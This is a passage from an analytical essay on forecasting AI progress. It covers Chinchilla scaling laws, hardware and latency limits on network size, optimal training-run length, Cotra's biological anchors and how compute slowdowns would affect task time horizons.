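N ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

L − L₀ ∝ 1/C^(αβ/(α + β))

Here L − L₀ is the excess loss, the loss above that of an ideal predictor. The exponent αβ/(α + β) is 0.155 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. With the original constants, ten times the compute therefore cuts the excess loss by 30%, and halving it takes 88 times as much compute. With the refitted constants, the figures are 34% and 49 times.

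If the network can't grow, all the extra compute goes into training text, and only the data term shrinks. If the text can't grow, only the size term does. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter network, the refitted formula gives these excess losses:

| Compute | Both grow | Only the text grows | Only the network grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 10 times | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.244 |
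| 100 times | 0.149 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| 1,000 times | 0.099 | 0.187 | 0.182 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.173 | 0.166 |

How the first tenfold increase in compute is split between network size and amount of training matters little, since a network of fixed size gets 83% of the improvement that growing both would bring. After a thousandfold increase, the fixed-size network gets 64% of that improvement, and another tenfold increase would lower its loss by less than 0.01, compared with about 0.03 if both grew.

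If compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, it increases tenfold in about a year and a half and a thousandfold in four to five years. A forecaster looking one or two years ahead can therefore mostly ignore how developers divide their compute, but one looking ten years ahead has to take it into account.

### What could keep networks from growing

A network has to fit in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and training needs more memory for the optimizer's state. Developers spread the network over many chips to make it fit. As long as everything fits, Epoch AI sees no fundamental barrier to training a larger network for longer. Finishing in a reasonable time is difficult, though, because the chips also have to move data.

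Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² reads and writes. The chip does about 6,700 operations for every number it moves when d is 10,000, but only about 67 when d is 100, so at the smaller size it may spend much of its time waiting for memory.

To finish a larger training run in the same time, developers have to divide the work into smaller pieces. In compute-optimal training, total compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, while the work in each batch grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A developer who doubles the parameters and keeps the same deadline needs four times as many chips, but each batch contains only about twice as much work, so each chip does about half as much before it must exchange results with the others. Epoch AI estimated that, for three-month runs on current hardware, efficiency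 would start to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 15 trillion parameters for a compute-optimal dense network.

At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP there is a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Training steps have to happen one after another, and in each step signals pass through all the layers forwards and backwards. With two exchanges between chips per layer in each direction, a step takes at least

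4 × layers × delay per exchange

With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, each training step takes 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run can then fit about 1.8 billion steps, or 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens in batches of 4 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a network with roughly 400 trillion parameters.

The limit applies to the number of tokens, so developers who keep their networks small would reach it with less compute. A network with 400 billion parameters and the same depth and batch size would reach the limit of 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens after about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute for the larger network. Larger batches would raise the limit in both cases, but with diminishing returns beyond some size.

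Other shortages will probably matter sooner. In a 2024 assessment, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each one would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

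Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power as the first constraint. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would produce a network with about 41 trillion parameters. If the network were dense, processing each token would take about 100 times as much compute as with Llama 3.1 405B, and the parameters alone would fill 82 terabytes. A mixture-of-experts design would reduce the compute per token but not the memory needed to store the parameters.

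Many developers would prefer a smaller network that is cheaper to run, but they may not have enough data to train one with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including images, video and some repetition. A run of that size needs a network of at least 1.7 trillion parameters if 20 quadrillion tokens are available, and 83 trillion parameters if only 400 trillion are. Developers who can't afford to serve networks that large would have to use the remaining compute for something else, such as reinforcement learning, where the returns follow different curves.

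### How long a training run can last

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by running them longer. In a study of 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

They can't keep getting longer, because chips and algorithms improve while a developer waits. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date and its training takes T years. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

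T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that the compute a dollar buys grows by 1.35 times. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.5 times a year to about 3.2 times. By the refitted formula, excess loss would fall by 19% a year instead of 24%. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that would bring them closer to the limits on moving data. Faster progress in algorithms would further shorten the best length for a training run, to less than six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch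 AI's range.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an effect on the world at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her formula was

training compute = F × H × K × P^a

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. K × P^a is the number of such stretches of experience needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and a are estimated from existing networks.

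Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She assumed the model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, which gave around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her estimate of network size therefore comes from the comparison with the brain, and she derived the amount of training from that size.

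She left no room for a smaller network to make up the difference by training for longer. The Chinchilla formula implies that this matters little. A network can't match a compute-optimal one more than about 7 to 10 times its size, so even unlimited training would only reduce her 300 trillion parameters to 30 or 44 trillion. Other uncertainties in her estimate are far larger, as the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* makes clear:

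| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² |
| As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 10% | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| All neural computation in evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

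Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these estimates are much too low. The genome estimate assumes the same computation per second as the brain-sized networks and a long horizon, but its network has fewer than a billion parameters instead of 300 trillion, so it requires about 10,000 times less compute. The assumed size therefore matters a great deal, though the horizon matters even more.

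Cotra's calculation, which allowed for cheaper chips, better algorithms and more spending, gave a median date of 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with what followed. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Effective compute, which multiplies real compute by the improvement in algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 her assumptions implied. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 and got a median of 2043. With the later growth rates, his version gives 2030.

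Cotra had relied mainly on a study of ImageNet classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't work directly on a task that no model performs yet. The 2018 reply about ImageNet applies here too, but with the opposite result. ImageNet was an old, easy problem and a poor guide to the hardest ones, for which algorithms improved faster.

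Cotra's assumption about model size remains untested. No model has had effects on the scale she defined, and developers don't publish the sizes of their best models. Li roughly estimated that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, about a sixtieth of Cotra's central figure.

### Task length if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon instead of a single threshold. In their model, the horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A measures how much better algorithms have become. Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which use compute. If developers' compute grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate eventually becomes proportional to that rate. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

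They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, models would reach a 50% chance of completing a one-month task in 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach it in 2033. At 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

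The model uses only total compute and leaves out network size. This works if developers keep dividing compute between network size and training data in roughly the same way. When Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon rose with training compute in both, but the gains levelled off for the largest models. They suspected this was because Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. A single slope for all 30 data points then explained 95% of the variation within the groups, up from 91%.

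This correction can be large. Actual training compute rises about 50-fold from the 8B to the 405B model, but under the refitted Chinchilla constants the compute-optimal equivalent rises about 260-fold, because the 405B model is close to compute-optimal and the 8B model is far from it. A forecaster who used raw compute would therefore overestimate how much a given increase helps when training text and model size grow together.

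Some levelling off remained after the correction. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They caution that the test covers only two model families.

Their estimate gives a rough idea of what would happen if networks stopped growing. With the refitted constants, a network trained on unlimited fresh text matches a compute-optimal network 6.8 times its size, which takes 42 times as much compute to train as a compute-optimal network of the smaller size. If the time horizon grows as C^0.454, further training could make the smaller network's horizon at most about 5.5 times as long. With the original constants, the limit is about 10 times. At METR's doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, these limits amount to between a year and a half and two years of progress.

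This calculation is crude because it assumes that models with the same loss have the same time horizon, and that the training method stays the same. Reinforcement learning breaks both assumptions, since it can raise a model's scores without lowering its loss on ordinary text. As a rough guide, though, longer pre-training alone could keep a forecast on track for a couple of years after networks stopped growing, but not for a decade.

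### Algorithms and the recent record

Some researchers attribute much more of the progress to algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same ability. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* puts that reduction at 170-fold for a model as good as GPT-3. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold each year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms contribute nearly half of the growth in effective compute.

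It's harder to say what would happen to that half if compute stopped growing. If better algorithms come only from large experiments, algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If they come from ideas that need little compute, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the growth of effective compute by only about 27%. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour matters too, and there halving compute growth slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, but they assumed that the number of researchers kept growing at its usual rate. None of these versions covers AI systems that themselves speed up research, which could weaken the link to compute much further.

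Expressing better algorithms as extra compute also hides which limit they relieve. A method that only makes training text more useful can at most remove the data term, which the Chinchilla fits estimate is equivalent to no more than 42 or 158 times the compute. A larger gain requires a method that helps a network of a given size represent more, or that finds better parameters than ordinary training does. The ResNet-50 results and the Densing Law are evidence that this happens for many skills. There is much less evidence of it for obscure facts, so forecasts of how many such facts models can recall should use growth in network size rather than effective compute.

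Since 2024, measured ability has improved faster than these forecasts assumed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of models' time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The compute used for final training runs probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-5 seems to have used less than GPT-4.5. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* links the faster growth in time horizons to models using more compute when they answer. Forecasts based only on training compute leave out this added compute.

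In the spring of 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 more doublings. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2028, before the 2029 date on Whitfill and colleagues' uninterrupted trend. But their main claim is about what happens when compute growth slows, and in OpenAI's projections the slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028.
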